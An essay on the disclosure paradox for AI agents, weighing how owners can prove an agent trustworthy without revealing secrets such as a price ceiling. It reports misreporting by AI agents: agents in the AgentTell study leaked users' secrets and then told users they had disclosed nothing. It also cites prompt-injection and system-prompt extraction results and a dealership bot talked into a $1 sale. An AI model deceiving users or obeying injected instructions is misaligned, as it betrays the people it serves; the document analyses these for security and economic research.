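# The disclosure paradox and the case for third-party inspection of AI agents

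## Why showing an agent to prove it trustworthy can defeat the purpose

The disclosure paradox is that revealing information to prove its worth can destroy that worth. Economists know it from the sale of inventions and trade secrets. It also arises with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act for a person or firm with little or no human approval of each step. Anyone who deals with an agent has reason to want proof that it is trustworthy, and the most direct proof is to show them its code, model and instructions. But someone who has seen these can often copy the agent or exploit it.

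Suppose a company sends an agent to negotiate a purchase of server hardware. The agent's prompt (its standing instructions) contains a ceiling price of $20,000 and a rule to honour any deal it makes. The agent asks a supplier to hold the stock until Friday and promises to pay the agreed price then. The supplier will lose money if it holds the stock and the agent backs out, so it wants evidence that the agent keeps its word. The company could send the supplier the prompt to show the rule about honouring deals, but this would also reveal the ceiling price.

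Suppose the company would pay up to $20,000 and the supplier would accept as little as $14,000. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) calls these limits reservation prices. The two sides are dividing the $6,000 between them, and a deal at $17,000 gives each half. A supplier who has read the prompt can refuse anything under $19,900, knowing that the company still does slightly better by agreeing than by walking away. The company's share then falls from half to under 2%.

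Agents of roughly this kind already trade. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite Pactum, whose agents negotiate within fixed limits with Walmart's suppliers, who are still represented by humans. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents running on its Claude models bought and sold goods for employees, and no human approved any deal once trading began. NDTV reports that 69 employees took part and that Anthropic wrote each one's prices and wishes into their agent's prompt.

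The secret limit is also the obvious target for the other side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a benchmark of agents' loyalty to the people they act for, includes an agent selling a used Honda Civic with an asking price of $15,000 and a private floor of $12,000. The simulated buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, the buyer's prompt bars the agent from ever putting its reservation price in a message. Sending the supplier the whole prompt would reveal the reservation price that this instruction is meant to protect.

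### Arrow's argument

Kenneth Arrow, an economist then at the RAND Corporation, described the underlying problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He argued that a market economy would spend too little on research, partly because information is difficult to trade as a commodity. It often costs very little to pass on. The first customer can reproduce it for next to nothing and so break the seller's monopoly. Legal protection helps only in part, because using information in production tends to reveal it, employees take it with them when they change jobs, and it is very hard to draw a boundary between one item of information and a similar one.

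Buyers of information also face a problem, which Arrow called a "fundamental paradox". They cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. Someone selling a cheaper way to make a dye has to describe the method before a manufacturer can judge it, but a manufacturer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay.

Arrow allowed one exception. Showing the information does no harm if the seller can keep property rights in its *use*. Where those rights are incomplete, the buyer has to decide on poorer grounds, such as what that class of information has been worth in the past. A supplier who cannot see inside a purchasing agent is in much the same position and will probably treat it like an average one. The owner of an unusually reliable agent then gets no credit for its reliability, which is why owners want to prove it.

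Richard Nelson had published a similar analysis of basic research in 1959, which Arrow cites. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson placed both papers largely within "market failure" theory, the study of why markets alone produce poor results. By then he had come to think that treating universities and other non-market institutions as mere repairs to a market was a distortion.

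Disclosing only part of the information does not avoid the paradox. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) points out that even general information about a discovery can bring a commercial advantage, especially when a reputable seller thinks the discovery is worth offering. Similarly, a supplier who sees an agent's prompt with the price blacked out still learns that there is a price ceiling. The Honda seller's instructions in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* guard against this by forbidding the agent to reveal the minimum price or even that a minimum exists.

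### What an agent consists of

Showing an agent means showing more than its prompt. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model with a harness and a scaffold around it. The model is a neural network, and its weights, often many billions of numbers set by training, determine its output. The harness is the code that repeatedly turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold is additional software that gives the model tools and, in many agents, a memory of earlier work.

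Anyone checking an agent has to decide how many of these parts to check. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for trust between organisations' agents, requires that outsiders be able to check both the model and the prompt actually running, because behaviour depends on both. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) also covers the adapter (a small add-on that adjusts a model for a particular job), the tools, and any other agents in the same workflow. Different firms often supply these components, so there may be no single firm able to show them all.

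Some parts of an agent contain more secrets than others. In the purchasing agent, the ceiling is in the prompt, and the memory may hold quotes from rival suppliers. The weights may well belong to a commercial provider that rents the model out, in which case the company has no weights to show. A supplier who did obtain them could not tell from billions of numbers whether the agent honours its deals, and would have to run it and watch what it does. So full disclosure can reveal the company's secret and still leave the supplier with most of the checking to do.

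The company in this example is the *owner*, the party whose agent is being assessed and whose secrets could be exposed. The supplier is the *counterparty*, the person or agent that must decide whether to trust the owner's agent. An *inspector* is a third party that examines the agent and reports a *verdict* to counterparties. The verdict can contain far less information than the inspector saw.

### How an agent differs from an invention

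The supplier only needs to know that the purchasing agent honours its deals. Someone could tell the supplier this and withhold everything else about the agent, including its ceiling price. That makes the agent's case easier, at least in principle, than Arrow's, where the dye manufacturer eventually needs the method itself.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) gives an example of such a fact in a bargaining experiment. A buyer and a seller haggle over one item, and the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each drawn at random between 20 and 100. In one setting both numbers are private, in another both are disclosed, and in an intermediate one a verifier confirms only that some price would let both sides profit. Both sides then know that bargaining is worthwhile without learning each other's exact numbers.

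An agent's owner has more to lose from disclosure than Arrow's seller does. The seller risks *appropriation*, where someone uses the information without paying. The owner also risks *exploitation*, where someone uses knowledge of how the agent works to manipulate it, attack it or out-bargain it. Reid and colleagues list exploitation among the ways that dealings between agents go wrong. One agent finds a flaw in the other and builds its strategy around it, and the side with better information or more capability is better placed to do so. The supplier in the example doesn't want to copy the purchasing agent, but can still take nearly all of the $6,000.

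Lenders object to publishing their credit-scoring formulas, which rate how likely a borrower is to repay, because applicants might game them and competitors might copy them. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) records both objections, but the remedies differ. A patent or a licence gives the lender some legal recourse against a competitor who copies the formula, but none against an applicant who has learned which answers raise a score.

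Arrow's exception therefore does little to protect the owner of a purchasing agent. The company could have the supplier sign a contract not to use the ceiling price, but it couldn't tell a supplier who used it anyway from one who bargained hard. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025), which applies Arrow's paradox to AI agents, notes that non-disclosure agreements need costly monitoring and lawsuits after the fact.

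Arrow also saw a benefit when inventions leak, because society does best if everyone can use an invention once it exists. A leaked ceiling price, by contrast, may save some haggling but mostly moves money from the buyer to the seller.

### Structured transparency

The supplier and the company both want an arrangement that reveals whether the agent honours deals without revealing its ceiling. Trask and colleagues (revised 2024) call this general aim *structured transparency*, which means deciding in advance who should be able to know what, when, and what they may do with it, and then enforcing those decisions. A secret ballot does this for votes, and a bomb-sniffing dog does it for luggage, since the handler learns that a bag is safe and nothing else about its contents. The framework has five components, which Trask and colleagues explain by comparison with posting a letter.

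| Component | In a letter | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | A test can run on the prompt and the model without anyone reading them |
| Output privacy | Leaving private matters out of the text | The result gives the supplier no clue to the ceiling |
| Input verification | The signature | The prompt and model under test really are the company's |
| Output verification | The wax seal | The agreed test really ran, and nobody altered its result |
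| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | Neither side alone can change the test or put the prompt to another use |

Output privacy matters even when the verdict is a single "yes", because that answer can reveal private information. How much it reveals depends on what the reader already knows. In the middle setting of *Who Should Know What?*, before the verifier reports, the buyer's value could be anything from 20 to 100, with an average of 60. A "yes" means that a profitable price exists. It tells a seller whose cost is 80 that the buyer's value is between 80 and 100, which raises the average to 90. For a seller whose cost is 25, the same verdict raises the average only to 62.5.

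Repeated questions are worse. If the supplier could keep asking whether the ceiling is above some figure, each answer would halve the range of possible ceilings. Seven answers would narrow a range of $15,000 to $25,000 to less than $80.

Input and output verification are nearly the same for a letter, because the post office does no computation on it. For an agent, they can fail separately. The company could submit a well-behaved showpiece instead of its real agent, which is a failure of input verification. Or it could submit the real agent and quietly drop the tests it fails, which is a failure of output verification. A supplier therefore needs both checks.

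Privacy also conflicts with verification, because the more a company shows a supplier, the more the supplier can check but the less the company keeps private. Trask and colleagues trace the difficulties of partial disclosure to three problems: copying, bundling and recursive oversight. Some of the same researchers later added a fourth, editing.

The *copy problem* is that whoever receives information controls what happens to it. Nothing technical stops the supplier from keeping the prompt for next year's contract or passing it to another supplier. This is Arrow's point about the first customer. Trask and colleagues concede that no tool will ever fully solve the problem. Tools, law and social pressure can only limit the damage.

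The *bundling problem* is that the fact someone needs often comes attached to facts they should not have. A driver's licence that proves the holder's age to a barman also reveals their name and address. Cutting out the date of birth and showing only that would not help, because it proves nothing once separated from the licence. The purchasing agent's prompt has the same problem. The company could send the supplier only the line about honouring deals, but the supplier could not know whether that line came from the real prompt or whether the next line cancelled it.

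*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) added the *edit problem*. Whoever holds a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. The paper's example is an AI model modified after its audit. The company could likewise show the prompt its agent really uses and later switch to a different one.

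With agents, the change need not be dishonest. Reid and colleagues imagine a procurement agent with authority to spend $20,000. Partway through a negotiation, its owner realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The claim that the agent stays within its limit is no longer true, although nobody changed the model or the prompt. An agent with a memory also changes a little with every task, so any inspection of it starts to go out of date immediately.

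An outside inspector can help with all of this by reading the whole prompt, confirming that the rule is there, checking later that nobody has changed it, and giving the supplier only a verdict. But the inspector then knows the ceiling and could misuse it, which is the *recursive oversight problem*. An inspector who works for many buyers would know many ceilings, more than any supplier could collect. Auction theory has a similar problem. Schlegel and Sun cite work by Akbarpour and Li showing that many standard auction designs are unworkable when auctioneers can exploit what they learn, unless something else constrains them.

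Trask and colleagues are hopeful that an auditor can learn the result of a test and nothing more, provided the test can run on data the auditor cannot read and the auditor can confirm that it ran correctly. That seems right for a test that someone can write down in full beforehand. It is less clear how well this would work for a question like whether an agent keeps its word, where a good inspector may want to look around before deciding what to test.

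### Four routes to proof

An owner who wants to prove something about an agent has four options. The simplest is *self-disclosure*, in which the owner shows the counterparty all or a chosen part of the agent and accepts any copying or exploitation that follows.

*Cryptographic proof* uses mathematics instead of disclosure. Its simplest tool is the *cryptographic commitment*, a published value that fixes a secret file without revealing it. The company runs its prompt, together with a long random number, through a function that returns a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Changing even a comma in the prompt would change the fingerprint, so the company cannot later pass off another prompt as the original. Without the random number, a supplier who could guess the prompt's wording might try every likely ceiling until a fingerprint matched.

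A commitment deals with the edit problem but doesn't show what the prompt contains. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. In Bluemke and colleagues' barman example, the barman could confirm that a customer is over the drinking age without seeing a name, address or date of birth. The company could similarly prove that its committed prompt contains the rule about honouring deals, but this wouldn't prove that the agent obeys the rule.

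A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is sealed hardware that lets a program work on the secret while the machine's operator can neither read its data nor change what it does. The hardware produces an *attestation*, a signed report that lets someone at a distance verify which program is running. Two firms' programs could bargain inside a TEE and delete what they learned if no deal followed. The seal is imperfect. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that recover secrets from timing and from patterns of memory access. An attestation also identifies a program without showing that it behaves well, so the supplier still needs some other reason to trust the program.

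The remaining option is an *outside inspector*, who examines the agent and gives counterparties a verdict. Unlike a proof, which needs an exact statement to prove, an inspector can use judgement and look into matters that nobody listed in advance. But the owner has to reveal the secret to one more party, and the counterparty has to decide whether to believe someone the owner may well be paying.

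## Decide what must be proved and what revealing it would cost

An owner who wants to prove an agent trustworthy should first write down what the counterparty needs to believe. The supplier in the hardware example needs to believe only that the agent will pay on Friday if it promises to. The broader claim that the agent is trustworthy is too vague for any method to prove.

### Three kinds of claim

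An *identity claim* is about which agent is running, such as "this answer came from version X". A *rule claim* is that the agent obeys a precisely stated limit, such as a spending cap. A *disposition claim*, such as "it keeps its word", is about how the agent tends to behave in situations nobody listed in advance. The kind of claim determines the least material that could support it, and showing more than that adds risk without proving anything further.

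Identity claims require the least disclosure. The owner has to supply a fingerprint of the agent and some evidence linking it to the answers the counterparty receives, but nobody has to read the agent itself. The link matters more than the fingerprint. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and displayed Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Inspecting all of Kimi's weights would not have revealed the substitution to a customer.

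To prove that an agent is bound by a rule, a company has to show the part of the system that enforces the rule. Suppose the company's bank wants to know that the purchasing agent can't spend more than $100,000 a day. If the payment software blocks anything above that, whatever the agent requests, the company can show the bank the blocking code and keep the prompt private. If the limit is only a sentence in the prompt, showing the sentence proves only that the company gave the instruction, and models don't always follow instructions. In 2023 someone told a Chevrolet dealership's sales bot to agree with anything the customer said, and it accepted an offer of $1 for a 2024 Tahoe. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) lists this case and advises developers to enforce critical behaviour outside the model.

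No single file can prove a claim about an agent's disposition, because the evidence is what the agent does. To show that the agent keeps its word, the company might need to reveal only a list of the promises the agent has made and whether the company paid, with the prices removed. The supplier would also need some assurance that the list is complete, since the company could leave out the deals it broke. Tests on new cases avoid that problem but take more work.

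Sometimes the owner can replace a disposition with a rule. If the company's order system automatically turns every promise by the agent into a binding purchase order, the supplier only has to check the order system. This is usually worth doing, because a rule is easier to prove and the owner has to reveal less.

### Why copying and exploitation cost different amounts

Appropriation does the most harm when the recipient competes with the owner, and exploitation when the recipient is doing business with the owner. The server supplier wants only the price ceiling, while a rival buyer might want only a copy of the agent. Any estimate of the harm from disclosure therefore has to specify who receives the material, and it should allow for the recipient passing it on.

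For the purchasing agent, the likely losses look like this:

| Part | If a rival copies it | If the supplier exploits it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's provider loses most, or the company if it trained its own model | The supplier can rehearse on a private copy until it finds an approach that works |
| Code | The rival saves the engineering work | The supplier learns which checks exist and which are missing |
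| Prompt | The rival saves a little writing | The supplier learns the ceiling and takes most of the gains |
| Memory | The rival learns what other suppliers charge | The supplier learns which offers it has to beat |
| Logs | The rival can train its own agent on them | The supplier learns how quickly the agent gives way |

The weights cost the most to produce, and a rival can take much of their value without seeing them. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. It is a normal way to make a small model from a large one, but competitors also do it without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) describes three Chinese laboratories that collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba,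 23 million over the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million over 14 days in July to DeepSeek.

All of these figures come from the injured party, and they count exchanges rather than money. Anthropic says distillation gives a rival strong capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. But the owner's loss is the business the rival goes on to win, not what the rival saves. The owner's lead can also be short. When Anthropic released a new model during one of the February campaigns, the laboratory MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

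Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. This makes showing the weights to anyone riskier, because a rival gains more from getting the weights themselves when the model is harder to copy through its answers.

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak contained no weights but exposed the harness, which competitors could study to improve their own products. Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX, told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems could also help sophisticated attackers work around its safeguards. Anthropic promptly removed the code but could not undo the leak, because more than 40,000 copies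 already existed, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

Logs also have commercial value. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors and used them for distillation. Anyone who discloses logs to support a disposition claim therefore risks giving away training data, yet logs are among the best evidence of how an agent behaves.

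### How much inside knowledge helps an opponent

Most measurements of exploitation concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a supplier's quotation, and the agent obeys them. *VeriGrey* (2026) compares two automated testers that try to make agents do this. One sees only what goes into the agent and what comes out, and the other also sees some of its inner workings. Their success rates depend heavily on the agent's defences:

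| Defence | Outside view only | Partial inside view | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% | 28.5 |
| Repeating the user's request after material the agent reads | 17.4% | 65.2% | 47.8 |
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | 5.2% | 21.6% | 16.4 |
| Restricting which tools the agent can use | 12.8% | 17.4% | 4.6 |

Repeating the user's request more than halves the outsider's success but barely affects the insider's. That defence works mainly because the attacker lacks inside knowledge, so an owner who relies on it has a lot to lose from disclosure. Restricting the tools works almost as well against the insider as against the outsider. An owner can therefore make disclosure less risky by changing the agent's defences before showing it to anyone. The two testers may also search differently, so inside knowledge may not explain the whole difference in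 their success.

*QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used leaked internal prompts to attack five simulated coding agents. The attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a baseline method, though here too the methods differed in more than what the attacker knew. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites an experiment in which well-resourced attackers with complete knowledge of the defences beat most prompt-based and filter-based ones in more than 90% of cases. Knowing just the names of the user and the model helped much less, raising success by 4.1% in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025).

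Many attacks need no inside knowledge. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts prompt injection and the abuse of an agent's tools in this group, while persistent backdoors often require at least partial access. The outsider in the VeriGrey tests succeeded 41.2% of the time against an undefended agent. Disclosure is responsible only for the increase from there to 69.7%, so an owner who attributes the whole 69.7% to disclosure will be too secretive.

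A supplier can get a better price without attacking anything, just by bargaining with the buyer's ceiling in mind, and some agents do this far more aggressively than others. *Who Should Know What?* scores each negotiation between 0 and 1. An equal split of the gains scores 1, a 90/10 split 0.36 and a failed negotiation 0. In negotiations of up to six messages, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.71 when agents knew only that a profitable price existed, and 0.83 when they knew both sides' exact limits. Grok 4.7 did far worse with the exact limits, averaging 0.17 instead of 0.71, and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.57 instead of 0.77.

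In those negotiations, each model faced a copy of itself and both sides had the information. A supplier who reads the company's prompt reveals nothing in return, so the harm from one-sided disclosure could well be larger. The company can't safely assume that every counterparty will exploit what it learns as fully as it can, or that none will, because it usually doesn't know which model the supplier uses, and the supplier could switch models after reading the prompt.

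Disclosure sometimes helps both sides, and researchers have tested whether agents cooperate better when they can read each other's code. *Who Should Know What?* separates *value discovery*, finding a trade that benefits everyone, from *value capture*, taking a larger share of it. When agents swapped several goods at once, knowing the other side's exact valuations helped some of them find better swaps. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 5 agents achieved 85.6% of the possible gains with this information, up from 72.1% when they knew only the other side's order of preference. But the purchasing agent and the supplier are negotiating only one price, so the ceiling is useful almost entirely for capture.

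### How secret the material already is

Revealing a secret does less harm if the counterparty could find it out anyway, and prompts are much less secret than many owners assume. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and told the models never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to talk each model into giving up the code, and succeeded with 296 (about 82%). A model was counted if it revealed the code even once, so the figure shows how many models can leak a secret, not how often they do. The code was also meaningless, and a model might be more or less likely to reveal a price or a password.

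Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also cite public collections of prompts that strangers extracted from more than 30 commercial AI products, and a study of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT in which 92.2% were vulnerable to extraction. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret. That is sensible advice for someone designing an agent, but handing over the prompt still carries a risk, because an honest supplier who would never try to extract a prompt may use one received by email.

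Ordinary haggling can also reveal the ceiling. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trains seller agents to work out buyers' hidden valuations from the conversation so they can concentrate on whoever will pay most. Every offer the purchasing agent makes or refuses is a clue to its ceiling.

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much browser agents reveal through their choices alone. An agent read a private fact about its user on one website, such as the user's trade union, then went to a second website for another task, such as registering for an event. The second site offered a separate route for each of several organisations, including the union, and a general route that worked equally well and revealed nothing. The user had told the agent not to tell any website about their accounts or personal details.

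Across six models, agents that knew a secret chose the option matching it in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. When the secret was something else, they chose any given option only 1.2% of the time, so a preference for particular options doesn't explain the result. In 1,383 sessions, the agent had written in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but it leaked the secret in 784 of them (56.7%). In about a third of all sessions with a leak, the agent then told the user it had disclosed nothing.

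Shahriar and colleagues used simple artificial websites and didn't test prices, so the 61.1% doesn't carry over to a negotiation. Some secrets, such as which bank the user had an account with, hardly leaked. But secrets leaked much more often when the agent had needed them for the earlier task, and a purchasing agent needs its ceiling to judge every offer. The agent's notes would also be weak evidence for the supplier that the agent would keep to a deal, even if the company showed it a memory file in which the agent had written "I will honour this deal".

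### The reverse information paradox

A firm that buys AI can lose secrets too. In Arrow's problem, a seller risks giving away information in order to sell it. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argues in *The Reverse Information Paradox* (2026) that AI also creates the reverse problem, in which the buyer risks giving away its own knowledge in order to use what it bought. The model performs better the more the firm tells it about its work, so the firm gives up know-how as well as money, and it learns very little about what the seller is learning in return.

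Nadella thinks the most valuable information a firm can leak is in the corrections its employees make to a model's mistakes. Each correction records something about how the firm works that a competitor could never buy. He wants firms to keep these records inside a boundary they control, along with their *evals*, the private tests that define what the firm counts as good work.

Microsoft sells cloud services to firms that want this sort of control, so the argument suits its business. But Anthropic supplies some evidence for it. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise, who thought Kimi was doing the work, revealed internal code and live credentials from several major companies. Moonshot had silently forwarded those requests to Claude, so they reached a foreign company the engineer had never chosen to deal with.

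A counterparty who asks for an inspection can face the same problem. The supplier would naturally draw on its own experience to write tests of whether the purchasing agent keeps its word. Those tests might reveal which kinds of order buyers have backed out of before, how long the supplier can afford to hold stock, and how much a cancellation costs it. If the buyer saw them, it would learn where the supplier is weak and could bargain accordingly. It could also adjust its agent to pass those tests without making it more reliable.

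An inspector may therefore have to hide the supplier's tests from the company, as well as the company's prompt from the supplier. Hiding the tests complicates the inspection and isn't always necessary. A supplier that is content with a standard public test has no tests to keep secret, although the company can then prepare for the test.

### Calculating the expected loss

The owner can now estimate what a disclosure would cost, by multiplying the probability of each harm by the damage it would do and adding the results:

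> **Expected disclosure loss = (pₐ × Dₐ) + (pₑ × Dₑ)**

Here pₐ is the probability of appropriation and Dₐ is the damage from it, while pₑ and Dₑ are the corresponding values for exploitation. Each probability should include only the increase that disclosure causes, since some of the harm could happen anyway.

If the company sends the supplier its whole prompt, the supplier could use it to push the price from $17,000, which splits the gains evenly, to $19,900. The company would lose $2,900. If the supplier pushes too hard and the deal collapses, the company would lose its whole $3,000 share of the gains, only $100 more.

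The probabilities are guesses. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a supplier that has read the ceiling will use it, and a 20% chance that a supplier that hasn't read it will work it out from the haggling and use it. Revealing the ceiling then raises the chance of exploitation by 60 percentage points, and 60% of $2,900 is $1,740. For appropriation, suppose there is a 5% chance that the prompt reaches a rival buyer, which would cost the company $1,000. This adds $50, so the total expected loss is $1,790, over 97% of it from exploitation.

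If sending the prompt is otherwise the company's best option, the company should pay at most $1,790 to prove the same thing another way. That figure covers one deal with one supplier, and showing the prompt to many suppliers would cost more. The figure also depends heavily on the guess about how the supplier will behave. If the increase in the probability of exploitation were 30% instead of 60%, the expected loss would fall to $920.

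The company could reduce the loss further by moving the ceiling out of the prompt and into a separate program that returns to the agent only whether an offer is acceptable. The supplier could then read the whole prompt without learning the ceiling.

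## Disclose it yourself, or offer something in its place

Once the company has moved the ceiling out of the prompt, it could send the supplier the rest of the prompt. If that would still reveal too much, the company can keep the agent private and offer something else, such as money it forfeits if the agent breaks a promise. The choice depends partly on what the supplier will think of a company that shows nothing.

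### Why silence looks bad

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) used the example of a seller with boxes of apples to explain why sellers might reveal even bad news. A box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many and may say nothing, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count them afterwards. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have got a better price by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a box with no label is probably empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number.

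Economists call this *unravelling*. Suppose agents' reliability is spread evenly from 0 (never keeps its word) to 1 (always does), and suppliers give better terms to agents they expect to be more reliable. If every owner stays silent, suppliers expect 0.5 from every agent, so owners whose agents score above 0.5 gain by showing their evidence. The remaining agents average 0.25, so owners of agents between 0.25 and 0.5 disclose as well. The average drops to 0.125, and this continues until only owners of the very worst agents have no reason to disclose.

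In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. The result holds only if communication is free and the buyer notices when something is missing. A supplier would notice if a company sent no logs, but probably not if it left out 12 of 200.

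### How a cost changes who discloses

Showing an agent to others usually has a cost. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to this kind of model. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises his result that a higher cost raises the threshold above which people disclose.

The threshold is easy to work out for the evenly spread agents. Let *c* be the cost of disclosure, on the same scale as reliability. An owner whose agent scores *t* gets *t* − *c* by disclosing. If everyone below *t* stays silent, suppliers expect a silent owner's agent to score *t*/2 on average. The owner exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

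> **t − c = t/2, so t = 2c**

| Cost of disclosure | Who discloses | Average score of the silent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone | 0 |
| 0.1 | Owners above 0.2 (80% of them) | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | Owners above 0.6 (40% of them) | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | Nobody | 0.5 |

When disclosure costs 0.1, silence is a bad sign, since no silent agent scores above 0.2. At 0.3, silence is much weaker evidence, because most owners are silent and some of them have agents that keep their word more often than not. At 0.5, silence is no evidence either way.

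The option to disclose can also leave most owners worse off. If nobody could disclose, every owner would get 0.5. With a disclosure cost of 0.3, the owner of an agent scoring 0.7 discloses because that leaves 0.4, while staying silent would bring only 0.3. Only owners of agents scoring above 0.8 end up with more than the 0.5 they would get if nobody could disclose. The calculation leaves out the benefit of suppliers learning which agents are reliable, and that benefit may be larger than the owners' losses.

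In the hardware deal, suppose that being thought perfectly reliable, rather than hopeless, is worth $3,000 to the company, which is its half of the gains. The expected loss from showing the whole prompt was $1,790, or about 0.6 of that. No company in that position would show its prompt, however good its agent, and the supplier shouldn't hold this against it. If the company moves the ceiling out of the prompt, only the $50 risk from rival buyers remains, which is less than 0.02 of the $3,000. All but the worst 3% or so of companies would then disclose, and one that still refused would look suspicious. So a supplier should estimate what disclosure would have cost the company before treating a refusal as evidence of an unreliable agent.

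The cost of disclosure can also fall with time. Zhu suggests this in lecture slides on Verrecchia's model, and it seems right for agents. A ceiling price matters much less once the deal has closed, so a company may be willing to show last year's logs even if it won't show this week's.

### Other reasons for silence

Some owners have no evidence to disclose. They may rent their model and have no right to disclose the weights, or they may never have kept logs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites work by Dye and by Shin showing that unravelling can fail when the other side is unsure whether someone is able to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free but one owner in five has no evidence, and those owners' agents are no better or worse than anyone else's. Every owner whose agent scores below about 0.31 can then stay silent and be mistaken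 for an owner without evidence.

Unravelling also depends on suppliers rewarding every small improvement in reliability, which a supplier can't do if it can only hold the stock or not. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) shows how this lets sellers be vague. To adapt one of its examples, suppose the supplier will hold the stock only if it expects a score of at least 0.75. Every company above 0.5 proves only that it is above 0.5. Those companies average 0.75, so the supplier holds stock for all of them, although only half would qualify if it knew their exact scores. The best companies have no reason to prove more, because the supplier already holds stock for them. The same game has another equilibrium in which every company reveals its exact score, so a supplier may be able to avoid the problem by refusing vague evidence from the start.

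The problem is more serious when the evidence of reliability also reveals something the counterparty can exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries close to war over territory. Country 2 may have a strong army or a weak one, and Country 1 doesn't know which. If Country 2 is strong, it would like to prove this by admitting inspectors, since Country 1 would then offer it a better share of the territory. But the inspectors would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 wouldn't risk a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. If it knew the weak point, it would attack. So a strong Country 2 keeps the inspectors out. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it then offers too little and they go to war. The purchasing agent's reliability is like the strong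 army, and its ceiling is like the weak point.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses a broad class of such games, in which the receiver uses what it learns to leave the sender barely willing to deal. It finds that a sender who chooses what evidence to show can do about as well as with an intermediary that knows everything and passes on only part of it. But the same game can also reach an outcome where the sender is worse off than if it had no evidence to show. In practice, a company using an agent would also need evidence that proved only that, say, its ceiling was above $16,000, and an ordinary prompt can't provide that.

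### Agents that read each other's code

Disclosure might be less dangerous if both sides did it. Game theorists have studied this with the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two rational players who meet once end up with 1 point each instead of 3.

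In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz modified the game so that each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 points each. If a player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) credits the copy-matching program to Preston McAfee.

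Matching code is too fragile to use in practice. If one programmer names a variable "price" and the other names it "cost", the two programs behave identically but defect against each other because their code differs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) calls equilibria of this sort "very brittle". A purchasing agent and a sales agent do different jobs and usually come from different firms, so their code would never match anyway.

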